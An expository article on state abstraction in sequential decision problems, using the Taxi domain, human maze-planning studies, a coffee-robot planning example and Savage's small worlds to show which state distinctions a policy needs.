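# State abstraction in sequential decisions: which differences between states a policy must respect

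## Decision problems, policies and state abstractions

State abstraction is the grouping of situations that a decision maker can treat as the same. It belongs to the theory of sequential decisions, in which an agent (a person, a robot, a computer program) acts repeatedly, and each action affects both the immediate reward and the next situation. A full description of such a problem usually contains far more situations than anyone could work through one by one, and much of the description is irrelevant to choosing an action. For example, a taxi driver on the way to a pickup needs to know where the passenger is standing, but not yet where the passenger wants to go.

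Turning that everyday observation into exact conditions takes a precise model of the decision problem.

### The model

The usual model is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has five parts:

- a set of states $S$, each a complete description of the situation at one moment;
- a set of actions $A$;
- transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$, the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$;
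- rewards $R(s, a)$, the immediate reward that the agent can expect from taking $a$ in $s$;
- a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which sets how much later rewards count.

The word "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action, so once these are known, earlier states and actions don't help predict it. In an MDP the agent sees the whole state, but an agent that sees only part of it may also need memory.

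A policy $\pi: S \to A$ is a rule that assigns an action to every state. (A random policy assigns a probability to each action.) The value of a policy in a state is

$$V^{\pi}(s) = E\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots \mid s_0 = s, \pi\right],$$

the total reward that the agent can expect if it starts in $s$ and follows $\pi$, with a reward $t$ steps away multiplied by $\gamma^t$. In a problem that goes on forever, a discount factor below 1 keeps this sum finite. A problem that comes to an end can do without discounting, which means setting $\gamma = 1$. The optimal value $V^*(s)$ is the highest that any policy achieves from $s$.

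The action value adds one free choice at the start:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^{\pi}(s').$$

This is the expected total from taking action $a$ once, whatever the policy would have done, and following $\pi$ from then on. When the policy that follows is optimal, the action value is $Q^*(s,a)$, and it satisfies the Bellman equation:

$$Q^*(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a) \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a').$$

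An action's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state, averaged over the possible next states. Because the equation defines $Q^*$ in terms of itself, algorithms can start from a guess for $Q^*$ and apply the right-hand side repeatedly.

An agent that knows $Q^*$ can act optimally by taking the action with the highest value in each state. There may be several optimal policies, which differ only in how they break ties between the highest-valued actions. These ties matter for abstraction because a state with two optimal actions is easier to group with other states than a state with only one.

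### The Taxi problem

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (Dietterich, 2000) introduced a small problem that researchers on state abstraction have continued to use. A taxi moves on a 5-by-5 grid in which four squares are landmarks, named Red, Green, Yellow and Blue. A passenger waits at one landmark and wants to go to one of the four. The taxi must drive to the passenger, pick them up, drive to the destination and put them down, which ends the episode. The destination may be the landmark where the passenger is already waiting, and the taxi must still do the pickup and the putdown.

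The state has four variables: the taxi's row, its column, the passenger's location (one of the four landmarks or inside the taxi) and the destination. That makes $5 \times 5 \times 5 \times 4 = 500$ states. The six actions are North, South, East, West, Pickup and Putdown. Every action gives a reward of −1, a successful delivery adds +20, and an illegal Pickup or Putdown gives −10. A move into a wall leaves the taxi where it is and gives the usual reward of −1.

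Versions of *Taxi* differ slightly. The one in the Farama Foundation's software library Gymnasium gives a reward of +20 for the delivery step, instead of −1 and +20 together. It never starts a passenger at the destination, so only 404 of the 500 states can occur. Jong and Stone (2005), in *State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables*, added randomness. An attempted move goes at a right angle to the intended direction with probability 0.2, and when the taxi first moves after picking up the passenger, the destination changes with probability 0.3.

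On the Gymnasium map, Red is in the north-west corner, Green in the north-east corner, Yellow in the south-west corner, and Blue one square west of the south-east corner. The walls all run north to south, and the taxi can only get between the two western columns and the two eastern ones through the centre square. The table gives $Q^*$ for the four moves when the taxi is on that square, with Dietterich's rewards, no noise and no discounting.

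| Passenger | Destination | North | South | East | West |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| in the taxi | Red | 13 | 13 | 13 | **15** |
| in the taxi | Green | **15** | 13 | **15** | 13 |
| waiting at Red | Green | 4 | 4 | 4 | **6** |
| waiting at Red | Yellow | 8 | 8 | 8 | **10** |

We can check the Bellman equation on the top row. If the taxi goes West with a passenger bound for Red, three more moves and a Putdown remain, with a total reward of $20 - 4 = 16$. The move West has a reward of $-1$, which brings the total to 15.

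With the passenger aboard, the states for destinations Red and Green need different actions, because West is the only best move for Red and a mistake for Green. While the passenger is still waiting at Red, the destination doesn't affect the choice of move, so West is best whether the trip will end at Green or Yellow.

Equal value is neither necessary nor sufficient for two states to share a best action. The two states with the passenger aboard are both worth 15 but have no best action in common. The same move is best in both states with the passenger waiting, but they are worth 6 and 10, because the ride from Red to Green is twice as long as the ride to Yellow.

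### Cells and distinctions

Abel (2019), in *A Theory of State Abstraction for Reinforcement Learning*, defines a state abstraction as a function $\phi: S \to S_\phi$ from the states of the original problem, called the ground problem, to a typically much smaller set of abstract states. The ground states that $\phi$ maps to the same abstract state form a cell, and the cells partition $S$. A distinction is a pair of ground states that $\phi$ puts in different cells.

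At one extreme, $\phi$ gives every state its own cell and does not reduce the number of states. At the other, it puts all the states in one cell, and the agent must act without knowing anything about its current state. One abstraction is finer than another if each of its cells fits inside a cell of the other. Many pairs of abstractions cannot be ordered this way, because each separates some states that the other groups together.

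The most familiar way to build an abstraction is to drop a variable. Suppose a state is described by variables $X$, which we keep, and $Y$, which we ignore. Jong and Stone write $[s]_X$ for the values of $X$ in state $s$, so dropping $Y$ gives the abstraction $\phi(s) = [s]_X$. Two states share a cell exactly when they agree on $X$. Dropping the destination from Taxi, for example, groups its 500 states into 125 cells of four.

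Dean and Givan (1997) remark in *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes* that abstractions made by keeping or dropping variables leave out most ways of dividing up the states. For example, three yes-or-no variables make eight states. Keeping or dropping each variable yields eight abstractions, but there are 4,140 ways to sort eight states into cells.

Taxi shows why the other abstractions are useful. The taxi needs the destination only once the passenger is aboard, so an abstraction can ignore it while the passenger is waiting. That leaves 100 cells for the waiting states (25 taxi positions times four passenger locations) and 100 for the states with the passenger aboard, 200 in all. No choice of which variables to drop produces these cells. The abstraction merges only 600 of the 124,750 pairs of states in Taxi.

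### Which states can share a cell?

An agent that uses an abstraction chooses one action, or one set of probabilities, for each cell. If $\pi_\phi$ is its policy over cells, then in the ground problem it behaves according to $\pi(s) = \pi_\phi(\phi(s))$. The value loss in a state is the reward that this behaviour gives up in comparison with an optimal policy:

$$V^*(s) - V^{\pi}(s).$$

The central question about state abstraction is which pairs of states in a given decision problem can share a cell without value loss.

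Merging the wrong pair of states can reduce the return by much more than the $Q^*$ table suggests. Suppose the taxi is on the centre square with the passenger aboard, and the states for Red and Green are merged. In the table, a wrong move loses 2 points, one for the step and one for the step back. But $Q^*$ is calculated for an agent that acts optimally after the mistake, which an agent that has merged the two states cannot do. If the action for the merged state is West, a passenger bound for Red arrives in good time, but with a passenger bound for Green the taxi goes west, turns round, comes back through the centre square (the only way east) and goes west again, forever. North and East likewise strand the passenger for Red, and South strands the one for Green. No fixed move works for both passengers, though a policy that picks its move at random would eventually get both home after much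 wandering.

The question concerns pairs, and some care is needed in going from pairs to larger cells. Consider a taxi with its passenger aboard in three states:

- On the Yellow square, bound for Green, the only best move is North, because of a wall to the east.
- On the centre square, bound for Green, North and East are equally good.
- On the centre square, bound for Blue, only East is best.

An abstraction could group the centre-square state for Green with either of the other two states, but not with both, since no move is best in all three. Sharing a best action is therefore not an equivalence relation, and whoever builds the abstraction has to choose where to put states with tied best actions. There may be no single coarsest abstraction that keeps an optimal policy available.

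An optimal policy can also be hard to find from within the abstraction, even if it chooses the same action in all the states of each cell. Jong and Stone give an example in which an agent that learns only about cells settles on the wrong action. The literature therefore contains several standards for merging states, some of which preserve only the optimal action while others preserve much more.

### Longer actions and shorter codes

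State abstraction differs from temporal abstraction, which joins sequences of actions into longer ones. In Taxi, "drive to the passenger and pick the passenger up" can serve as a single action, although the number of steps it takes depends on the starting square. An agent with such actions has fewer decisions to make, but each decision may still depend on the full state. Dietterich, in *State Abstraction in MAXQ Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, complained that earlier work nearly always gave each long action access to the entire state space. The two kinds of abstraction combine well. For example, the destination is irrelevant throughout the long action of fetching the passenger. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, 2020) studies state and action abstraction separately before combining them.

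State abstraction also differs from compression meant for reconstruction. Gymnasium encodes the four Taxi variables as one whole number from 0 to 499, and all four can be recovered from it, so this short code merges no states. A lossy code does merge states, but if its designer judges it by how well it reproduces the original description, a wrong destination counts as the same error before the pickup as after it. For a policy, that error is harmless before the pickup and can be ruinous afterwards. Abel's 2019 paper borrows tools from the theory of data compression, but it trades compression against the agent's performance and gives no separate value to reproducing the state accurately.

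### Origins

State abstraction is older than most of the artificial intelligence research that uses it. Abel traces it to Ward Whitt's 1978 work on approximating dynamic programs. Dynamic programming methods solve decision problems using equations like Bellman's, but they slow down as the number of states grows. Merging states (which operations researchers call aggregation) was therefore a natural way to make large problems tractable.

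Dean and Givan drew on a second line of work, the computer science algorithms that shrink an automaton, a simple abstract machine, to the smallest one with the same behaviour. Their model minimization does this for an MDP. It first groups states with the same rewards into cells, then splits any cell whose members differ in their chances of reaching some other cell, until no such cell remains. An exact solution of the reduced problem yields an exact solution of the original. Dean and Givan also noted that their method is closely related to the "lumpability" of Markov chains in probability theory, which are random processes without a choice of action.

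By the 2000s, researchers had proposed many ways to merge states but had no common account of how they related. Li, Walsh and Littman (2006) supplied one in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* by classifying the proposals according to what each preserves. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, by the same three researchers, summarizes the classification as having five classes. The strictest preserves the rewards and transition probabilities of every action, and the most permissive preserves only the optimal action.

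## The argument for ignoring most of the state

An agent with few actions can only do a few different things at any moment, however many states it might be in. The case for merging states rests on this imbalance, and it has four steps:

1. A policy affects the world only through the actions it selects.
2. If the same action is optimal in two states, the agent can follow the same instruction in both and lose nothing.
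3. An agent with $m$ actions therefore needs at most $m$ cells to act optimally, however many states there are.
4. The costs of storing a policy, planning and learning grow with the number of states, and that number grows exponentially with the number of variables.

If this is right, an agent could ignore most of the detail in its state, act as well as before and avoid most of the work. The bound of $m$ cells is a small theorem, and the standard methods do take more work as the state becomes more detailed. But the conclusion also depends on finding the cells, which may take more work than merging states saves.

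### Why a few cells are enough for acting

In an MDP, by definition, how the agent chose an action makes no difference to what follows. Two agents that take the same action in every state have the same expected reward, even if one uses the whole state and the other uses very little of it.

The bound follows quickly. Every MDP with finitely many states and actions and a discount factor below 1 has an optimal policy $\pi^*$ that picks one definite action in each state. We can use that policy as the abstraction:

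$$\phi(s) = \pi^*(s).$$

If we group states by the action that a fixed optimal policy $\pi^*$ takes in them, one cell holds all the states in which it goes North, another all those in which it goes South, and so on, so there can't be more cells than actions. A policy that takes each cell's action (North in the North cell) reproduces $\pi^*$ in every ground state, so the value loss is zero everywhere. A state with two best actions goes in the cell of whichever one $\pi^*$ picks.

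In Taxi, then, six cells are enough for all 500 states. Fewer would not be enough, because each of the six actions is the only optimal one in some state. For example, South is the only optimal action when the taxi is on the Red square carrying a passenger bound for Yellow. The abstraction that ignores the destination until the pickup has 200 cells, but a designer can build it from one simple fact about one variable, whereas building the six cells requires a complete optimal policy.

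*Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, 2016) gives a more extreme case, a grid called Upworld with $N$ rows and $M$ columns. The agent starts in the lower left corner and can move left, right or up. It receives a reward for every move that ends in the top row and for no other move. Going sideways never brings it closer to the reward, so "up" is optimal in every state. All the states in a row have the same action values, so merging states with equal action values reduces $N \times M$ states to $N$. The paper's grid has 10 rows and 4 columns, so its 40 states become 10, and there would still be only 10 if the grid had a million columns.

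A single cell is enough for acting, since the agent can go up without knowing where it is. The rows have different action values only because an agent further from the top has to wait longer for its reward. If each rewarded move is worth 1 and $\gamma = 0.95$, going up is worth 20 from the row just below the top and about 13.3 from the bottom of a ten-row grid. An agent would need those numbers to decide whether to pay an entry fee, but not to choose its moves once it is in the grid.

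The bound doesn't depend on what a state is, so it still applies if the agent's "state" is everything it has ever observed. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (Majeed, 2021) studies such agents and shows that they can act optimally in a very wide range of environments, but this result depends heavily on their having access to appropriate abstractions.

### What a large state space costs

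Twenty yes-or-no variables describe $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ states. With six actions, a table of action values has over six million entries. Each variable that the agent can drop halves the number of states, so dropping ten of the twenty leaves 1,024.

Storage is usually the smallest of the problems. A planner that applies the Bellman equation to every state has to go through the whole table many times, and a learner has to gather experience in enough of the states to fill it in. Abel and colleagues point out that many of these methods take time or data polynomial in the number of states. But the number of states grows faster than any polynomial in the number of variables. For a robot that arranges objects, it grows exponentially with the number of objects.

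Some planners avoid the full table by searching forward from the current state, but every extra step multiplies the number of futures to examine. *The Value of Abstraction* (Ho, Abel and colleagues, 2019) describes search methods that merge states with the same optimal action, which reduces the branching caused by random outcomes.

Konidaris (2019), in *On the necessity of abstraction*, argues that an agent meant for many different tasks needs abstraction. One of his examples is AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess in about four hours by playing against itself. Its designers gave it the board as an 8-by-8 array, with each square either empty or holding one of six types of piece in one of two colours, and allowed it only legal moves. A general-purpose robot would start with camera images and motors. It might also have to juggle or schedule a flight, so nobody could supply a suitable description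 for every task in advance. The robot would have to work out for itself that the lighting and the style of the pieces don't matter in chess.

The designers' description leaves out a great deal. A one-megapixel colour image can take about $10^{7{,}200{,}000}$ different values, while the array has $13^{64}$ settings, or about $2 \times 10^{71}$, most of which no game could reach. But $10^{71}$ is still far too many to list, so even a good description made chess manageable only in combination with search and a neural network that generalizes from one position to others.

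Neural networks have learned to play Atari video games directly from the pixels, with no separate abstraction step, which seems to count against Konidaris's claim that abstraction is necessary. Konidaris answers that such a network passes the image through many layers and bases its policy only on the last one, which pushes it towards a more compact description of its own. This seems right, but it makes the claim hard to refute, because almost any successful learner would count as having abstracted.

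### Finding the cells without solving the problem

The proof that $m$ cells are enough starts from an optimal policy, so anyone who builds the six Taxi cells this way already knows what to do in all 500 states and doesn't need the cells.

Abel and colleagues accept this objection for exact abstractions, which they say often require solving for optimal behaviour, "thereby defeating the purpose of abstraction". In their experiments, they solved each problem first and then grouped states with similar action values. The results therefore show how many states can be merged for a given loss, but not whether merging saves time overall.

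Their way out is to merge on approximate similarity, using quantities that an agent could plausibly learn before it has solved the problem. For example, two states can share a cell if every action gives them nearly the same reward and nearly the same chance of reaching each cell. Checking this takes no knowledge of $Q^*$, and the researchers prove a limit on the value that the agent can lose. Approximation also helps when no two states match exactly. In a randomly generated problem with 100 states and three actions, no two states had identical action values, so exact merging on those values saved nothing. (Three cells would still have been enough for acting.)

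A test based on rewards and transitions is only a partial answer, because it separates many states that share a best action. In Taxi, an exact version would separate states that differ only in the passenger's destination, even before the pickup, because the destination affects later rewards. Konidaris also notes that finding the smallest approximate model is NP-hard, so no known efficient method works in every case.

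Another approach is to start with very few cells and add detail only when it helps. Rosas (2026), in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion*, bounds the error in an agent's value estimates by the sum of a learning error, which comes from not having finished solving the coarse problem, and an abstraction error, which comes from the coarseness itself. While the learning error is much larger, finer cells would be wasted effort. When it has fallen to about the size of the abstraction error, more practice on the coarse problem gains little, and the agent switches to a finer abstraction. The agent never needs the full solution in advance, but it does need an estimate of how much the merged states differ. Rosas tested the method on problems small enough to write out as tables, where that estimate is easiest to get.

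The work of finding cells can also be spread over many tasks if the agent can reuse them. If the search takes as much work as solving ten tasks and halves the work on each later task, the savings equal the work of the search after twenty later tasks. Konidaris makes a similar point about longer actions. Within a single task, the work of discovering them leaves little room for improvement, while across many tasks the difficulty is predicting which ones will be useful later. Abel accounts for the objection in his dissertation by requiring that a good abstraction take little work to construct, as well as preserve near-optimal behaviour and reduce planning or learning time.

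An agent gains more from ignoring a variable when it can reuse the judgment that the variable is irrelevant, since it apparently has to consider the variable to make that judgment. Someone has to work out only once that a taxi can ignore the destination until the pickup, and the taxi then benefits on every trip. An agent that met a new problem each time and had to check every variable again would gain much less. People are often in that position, and psychologists have studied how they deal with it.

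### How people simplify a maze

Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan* (published in *Nature* in 2022), asked whether people leave out details that their plans don't need. They call a simplified picture of a task a construal. In their mazes, a construal $c$ is a set of obstacles that the person takes into account, and the person plans as if the others were not there. Its value is

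$$\text{VOR}(c) = U(\pi_c) - C(c),$$

where VOR stands for "value of representation". The plan $\pi_c$ is the best one for the simplified maze, $U(\pi_c)$ is the reward that this plan earns in the real maze, and $C(c)$ is the number of obstacles in the construal. Every step costs one point and so does every obstacle included, so an obstacle is worth including only if knowing about it saves more than one step. Leaving out the wrong obstacle can be very expensive, because a plan that ignores it may run into it and stay stuck.

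A construal keeps every position in the maze and simplifies what happens when the person moves, so strictly speaking it isn't a state abstraction. But if we count the layout of the maze as part of the state, ignoring an obstacle amounts to dropping a variable.

In the first experiment, 161 participants steered a dot through twelve mazes on an 11-by-11 grid. Each maze had the same cross-shaped wall in the centre and a new arrangement of seven obstacles. Afterwards the participants rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. Across the 84 obstacles, they tended to report greater awareness of those the model predicted they would include (effect size $w = 0.52$, conventionally large).

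To test whether people simply notice whatever they look at or pass on the way, the researchers designed mazes in which some obstacles mattered for the choice of route but lay far from the best path. The obstacles disappeared once the participant started moving, and 78 participants then had to say which of two obstacles had been in the maze. The model predicted their accuracy too, even after the researchers allowed for the memories of two control groups, one that saw the same patterns without planning and one that followed a trail of breadcrumbs along an earlier participant's route. The researchers also compared the model with ten other predictors, including distances in the maze and the by-products of two search algorithms. On all nine measures, removing value-guided construal from the combined analysis reduced the fit more than removing any other predictor, or all but one.

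This is good evidence that people plan selectively. The paper's stronger conclusion, that they balance complexity and usefulness optimally, has held up less well. *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning*, a paper in *eLife*, reanalyses two of the original data sets and adds a new experiment. People were more aware of an obstacle if they were also aware of its close neighbours, even when the obstacle was irrelevant. A modified model, which averages each obstacle's predicted importance with that of obstacles within three squares, fit all three data sets better. In the new experiment, the improvement came from mazes with relevant obstacles on both the left and the right. So people seem to keep some distinctions because of where the obstacles are on the screen, whether or not the plan needs those distinctions.

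Mazes are also a very simple setting. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) extends the same model to driving, where a plan that leaves out a car in the passing lane could cause a crash.

Ho and colleagues left open how people find a good construal. To get their predictions, they solved the maze with each of the 128 subsets of its seven obstacles and scored each resulting plan in the real maze. This is much more work than solving the real maze once, so people can't be saving effort that way. The researchers suggested in TheScienceBreaker that a person could start with the simplest construal and add obstacles as needed.

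Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026), in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, developed a model that works along these lines. It starts with only the dot, the goal and the central cross, and plans a path through the otherwise empty maze. It then simulates following the path, checking each step against the real maze. If an obstacle blocks the path, the model adds it and plans a new path from there. It may also drop obstacles from memory if it hasn't needed them for a while. Most irrelevant obstacles never enter the plan, and the model doesn't first have to identify them as irrelevant. This partly answers the worry that ignoring a variable requires considering it first.

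Chen and colleagues compared the two models on the data from the original nine experiments. On the memory test, the models were nearly tied, with correlations of 0.95 for just-in-time planning and 0.93 for value-guided construal. The gap was wider in two experiments where participants uncovered hidden obstacles with the mouse (0.88 against 0.65, and 0.95 against 0.74). But that setup suits just-in-time planning, which finds obstacles one by one, because participants could not see the obstacles in advance.

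In a more decisive test with a different task, people predicted where a ball would land after falling through a set of obstacles. Some obstacles were almost certain to touch the ball but made no difference to where it landed. Others would touch it only about half the time but mattered a lot when they did. Value-guided construal predicts better memory for the obstacles that matter, and just-in-time simulation predicts better memory for the ones the ball hits. People's memories fit the second prediction, with a correlation of 0.84 for just-in-time simulation and −0.65 for value-guided construal. At least in this task, people remembered the obstacles that came up in their simulation, whether or not those obstacles affected the answer.

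Simplifying doesn't always help, even in these small worlds. In simulations on 40 random mazes, the just-in-time model did best under most assumptions about how heavily to penalize memory and computation. But when the penalty was high for computation and low for memory, planning with every obstacle from the start did better. The method also relies on obstacles that matter only at close range and stay visible throughout. A taxi with a limited tank would be a harder case, because looking one step ahead reveals no problem until the fuel runs out, when it is too late to plan a stop for more.

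## Why a few distinctions may still need many variables

An agent with $m$ actions needs at most $m$ cells to act optimally, but this doesn't limit how many variables it must read to know which cell it is in. The two numbers are easy to confuse because dropping variables is the most familiar way to merge states.

### Parity

Suppose an operator faces a row of $n$ switches, each on or off, and two buttons, Left and Right. Left is correct when an even number of switches are on, and Right is correct when the number is odd. The game ends after one press, which earns 1 point if correct and nothing if wrong. Two cells, one for even and one for odd, are enough to determine the correct button.

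Now suppose the operator ignores one switch. The states form pairs that differ only in that switch. The two states in each pair need different buttons, but the operator presses the same one in both. The policy is therefore right in exactly half the states, whichever switch the operator ignores and however they use the others. With 20 switches, an operator who reads 19 is right in 524,288 of the 1,048,576 states, the same number as an operator who reads none and always presses Left.

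A policy that is wrong in half the states can still earn well over half the reward if those states are rare. For example, if one switch is on only 1% of the time, independently of the others, an operator who assumes it is off and reads the rest will be right 99% of the time.

Having few cells and having few variables save different things. With two cells and two buttons, a learner has four action values to store instead of about two million, but somebody still has to wire up and read all 20 switches. (Reading them takes almost no memory. The operator can walk along the row and remember only whether the count so far is even or odd.)

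Parity is an extreme case, but most rules depend on every variable. Four switches have 16 states, so there are 65,536 rules that assign Left or Right to each state. Of these, 64,594 (98.6%) depend on all four switches. If designers can often drop variables in practice, that is because real problems have much more structure than a random rule.

### Relevance depends on the state

An agent may be able to ignore a variable in some states and not in others. Jong and Stone define this precisely. As before, $X$ stands for the variables that the agent keeps and $Y$ for the ones it might ignore. $Y$ is policy-irrelevant at a state $s$ if a single action $a$ is optimal in every state that agrees with $s$ on $X$:

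$$\exists a \;\; \forall s' \text{ with } [s']_X = [s]_X: \quad Q^*(s',a) = \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a').$$

In Taxi, the destination meets this condition whenever the passenger is waiting. Dropping it only in those states leaves 200 cells and loses no reward, but the taxi needs it once the passenger is aboard. A deterministic policy that ignores the destination then follows one fixed route from each pickup point, and it can't get past the first landmark where it chooses Putdown. If that is the wrong landmark, the Putdown fails and the taxi repeats it forever, losing 10 points each time. If all four destinations are equally likely, such a policy delivers at most one passenger in four.

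Jong and Stone's statistical tests found four squares at the bottom middle of the map where the destination doesn't matter even with the passenger aboard. Walls close these squares off on both sides, so North is optimal for every destination and for every place a waiting passenger might be. One cell can therefore replace eight on each square, which reduces the 200 cells to 172.

But no variable is irrelevant everywhere. Taxi needs only six cells, and it needs all four variables to tell them apart.

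### Copies and substitutes

If an agent can ignore a set of variables in some state, it can also ignore any subset of them. But being able to ignore each variable separately doesn't mean it can ignore them all together, as Jong and Stone point out in a footnote. If we duplicate a variable that always matters, the agent can ignore either copy as long as it keeps the other, but it can't ignore both. Suppose a taxi shows the destination on both the meter and a phone. The driver needs only one of them. A designer who tested the variables one at a time, and then dropped every one that could be ignored, would remove the destination altogether.

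Copies cause trouble because some combinations of values never occur. In *Decision-Centered Abstractions via Orthogonal Estimation of Difference-of-Q Functions*, Cao and Zhou work with the gap between the values of two actions. By their definition, a variable is needed if two possible states differ only in that variable and have different gaps. They show that if every combination of values can occur, an agent can drop all the other variables at once without changing any gap. This holds because, when two states agree on the needed variables, we can turn one into the other by changing the remaining variables one at a time, and no single change affects the gap. With two displays, the argument fails because the first change would lead to a state in which the meter and the phone disagree, and that state never occurs.

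Under Jong and Stone's definition, ties can cause the same problem even when every combination does occur. Here is an example with two lamps and two actions:

| First lamp | Second lamp | Optimal action |
|---|---|---|
| off | off | Left |
| off | on | Left or Right |
| on | off | Left or Right |
| on | on | Right |

An agent can act optimally by watching only the first lamp and going Right when it is on. Watching only the second lamp also works, but an agent that watches neither will sometimes choose the wrong action. Cao and Zhou's definition keeps both lamps because each affects the gap between Left and Right. This is safer, but the policy needs only one.

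The parity switches are the opposite of copies, since each is useless without all the others. A designer who scores variables one at a time can therefore misjudge both, because a copy seems useless when all the other variables are known, and a parity switch seems useless by itself.

### Variables that matter indirectly

A variable can matter even when the reward doesn't depend on it directly. Suppose each move in Taxi uses a unit of fuel and a taxi with an empty tank can't move, while the reward function stays the same. Fuel then helps predict whether the passenger will arrive, and the reward depends on that.

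Dearden and Boutilier's *Abstraction and Approximate Decision Theoretic Planning* describes a procedure for finding such variables. Its example is a robot that fetches coffee from a shop across the street. Six two-valued variables make 64 states: whether the robot is in the office or at the shop, whether it has coffee, whether the user has coffee, whether it is raining, whether the robot has an umbrella, and whether the robot is wet. At each step the robot earns 0.8 if the user has coffee and 0.2 if the robot is dry. It can cross the street, buy coffee, hand over the coffee or pick up the umbrella, and any of these actions may fail.

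The procedure works as follows:

1. Start with the variables that have the greatest direct effect on the reward. Once we know whether the user has coffee, the reward can vary by only 0.2, but if we know only whether the robot is wet, it can still vary by 0.8. So the list starts with the user's coffee.
2. For each action that can change a variable on the list, add the variables that determine whether it does. Handing over coffee works only if the robot is in the office and has coffee, so both of these join the list.
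3. Repeat this for the new variables until there is nothing to add. The results of buying coffee and crossing the street depend on where the robot is, which is already on the list. The search ends with three variables.
4. Delete all the other variables and give each cell the midpoint of the rewards inside it, which is 0.9 if the user has coffee and 0.1 if not. Solve this smaller problem and use its policy in the original one.

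The 64 states become eight. Of the three variables that remain, only whether the user has coffee appears in the reward. The procedure builds the cells from the description of the actions, so it avoids the circularity of first requiring an optimal policy for the original problem.

Because the list includes everything that influences anything on it, all the states in a cell have the same chance of reaching each other cell, whatever the action. They can differ only in their rewards. Let $\delta$ be the largest difference between the rewards of two states in the same cell. The value loss in any state is then at most

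$$\frac{\gamma\,\delta}{1-\gamma}.$$

The agent can lose up to $\delta$ at every step after the start, and the bound is the discounted sum of those losses. The starting state's reward is the same for every policy, so the sum begins with $\gamma\delta$. If the list includes every variable in the reward, $\delta$ and the loss are both zero.

For the coffee robot, $\delta = 0.2$ and $\gamma = 0.95$, so the bound is 3.8. The policy makes a mistake in only one situation. When it is raining and the robot is in the office, dry, with no umbrella and no coffee to deliver, it goes straight out instead of picking up the umbrella first. It then loses about 3 of the 15.7 points it could have expected.

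The robot also happened to settle on a harmless action for when the user has coffee, since all its actions are then equally good in the reduced problem. If it had settled on crossing the street, it would have got wet whenever it rained.

The bound is absolute, so it may not be very useful when little reward is available. Dearden and Boutilier note that if the robot could not get coffee, the best it could do would be to stay dry, but the reduced problem ignores staying dry.

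In their larger tests, a 256-state abstraction of a 2,048-state coffee problem took under 10 seconds to solve, compared with 1,588 seconds for the full problem. The average loss was 0.22, with optimal values ranging from 22.4 to 42. Abstraction worked much less well on a manufacturing problem that they hadn't designed with it in mind. Reducing that problem from 512 states to 32 gave an average loss of about 6 on a scale from 0 to 20.

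The savings depend heavily on the starting list. If it includes staying dry, the procedure adds rain and the umbrella, and the robot is back to 64 states for the sake of a reward of 0.2. The savings also depend on how the designer describes the actions. Crossing the street changes the robot's location and may also get it wet. If the description doesn't separate these two effects, the procedure adds rain and the umbrella even when staying dry is not on the starting list. No quick method is sure to find the best starting list, because the most useful single variable may not belong to the most useful pair.

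Another limitation is that the procedure must either keep a variable in every state or drop it from every state. In Taxi, the reward for a delivery depends on the destination and the locations of the taxi and passenger, so the procedure keeps all four variables and the problem still has 500 states. A designer has to find the 200 cells another way.

The procedure can also keep variables that make no difference to any choice. Suppose the robot gets a bonus of 0.5 every Friday, whatever it does. A designer who started with all the variables in the reward would still keep the day of the week. Cao and Zhou give a narrower criterion for rewards that are a sum of separate terms. They keep a variable only if it and the current action can both influence the same term, now or later. This criterion drops the day of the week but keeps rain, because the weather and the choice to cross the street together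 determine whether the robot gets wet. Both methods take the reward as given, so they may discard variables that matter if a designer has left something out of the reward by mistake.

### Savage's small worlds

These examples all start from a complete list of variables, which people rarely have when they make real decisions. The statistician Leonard Savage raised this problem in 1954, when he set out a theory in which a rational person picks the option with the highest expected utility, the average value of its possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Taken literally, the theory is about a single decision, how to live one's whole life. In practice people isolate a much smaller problem, which Savage called a small world. Each state in a small world groups together one or more states of the full problem, the grand world. According to Binmore's *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*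 (2017), Savage called it "preposterous" to use his theory outside a small world. But he had no practical test for whether a particular small world was good enough.

One of Savage's examples is a man called Jones who is choosing between a sedan and a convertible at the same price. We can add some numbers. Thinking only of the cars, Jones values the convertible at 10 and the sedan at 8, so he should buy the convertible. But its value to him depends on whether he gets to take a long holiday somewhere warm:

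| | Holiday (probability 0.3) | No holiday (0.7) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convertible | 12 | 5 | 7.1 |
| Sedan | 8 | 8 | 8 |

In this finer description the sedan is better. A still finer one, with repair bills or a new job, might reverse the choice again.

A coarse description can also distort a person's apparent beliefs. Suppose Jones thinks a sunny summer and a rainy one equally likely, and a convertible would be worth 9 to him in a sunny summer and 3 in a rainy one. A ticket that wins him the car if the summer is sunny is then worth three times as much to him as one that wins it if the summer is rainy. An observer who assumed the prize had a fixed value would conclude that Jones thinks sun three times as likely as rain. Savage showed that choices like these can satisfy all his axioms within the small world, so they may not reveal the observer's error.

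The philosopher James M. Joyce addressed this problem by arguing that each coarse outcome should have the average value of the finer outcomes it contains, weighted by their probabilities, as Thoma and Weisberg (2017) explain in *Risk writ large*. Expected utility is then the same in both descriptions. Jones's mistake was to value the convertible at 10 when the average was 7.1. In Joyce's account, a person also refines a small world step by step towards a grand world, as Allwein, Yang and Harrison (2011) describe in *Qualitative Decision Theory via Channel Theory*. The process is complete when no further fact would change how much the person values any outcome.

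Averaging preserves the ranking of a fixed set of options, but a finer description may add options. If Jones can wait to hear about the holiday, he can plan to buy the convertible if he gets the holiday and the sedan if he doesn't. That plan is worth $0.3 \times 12 + 0.7 \times 8 = 9.2$, which is 1.2 points more than the better car bought now. So he loses 1.2 points by merging the two cases if he can wait, but nothing if he must choose before he knows.

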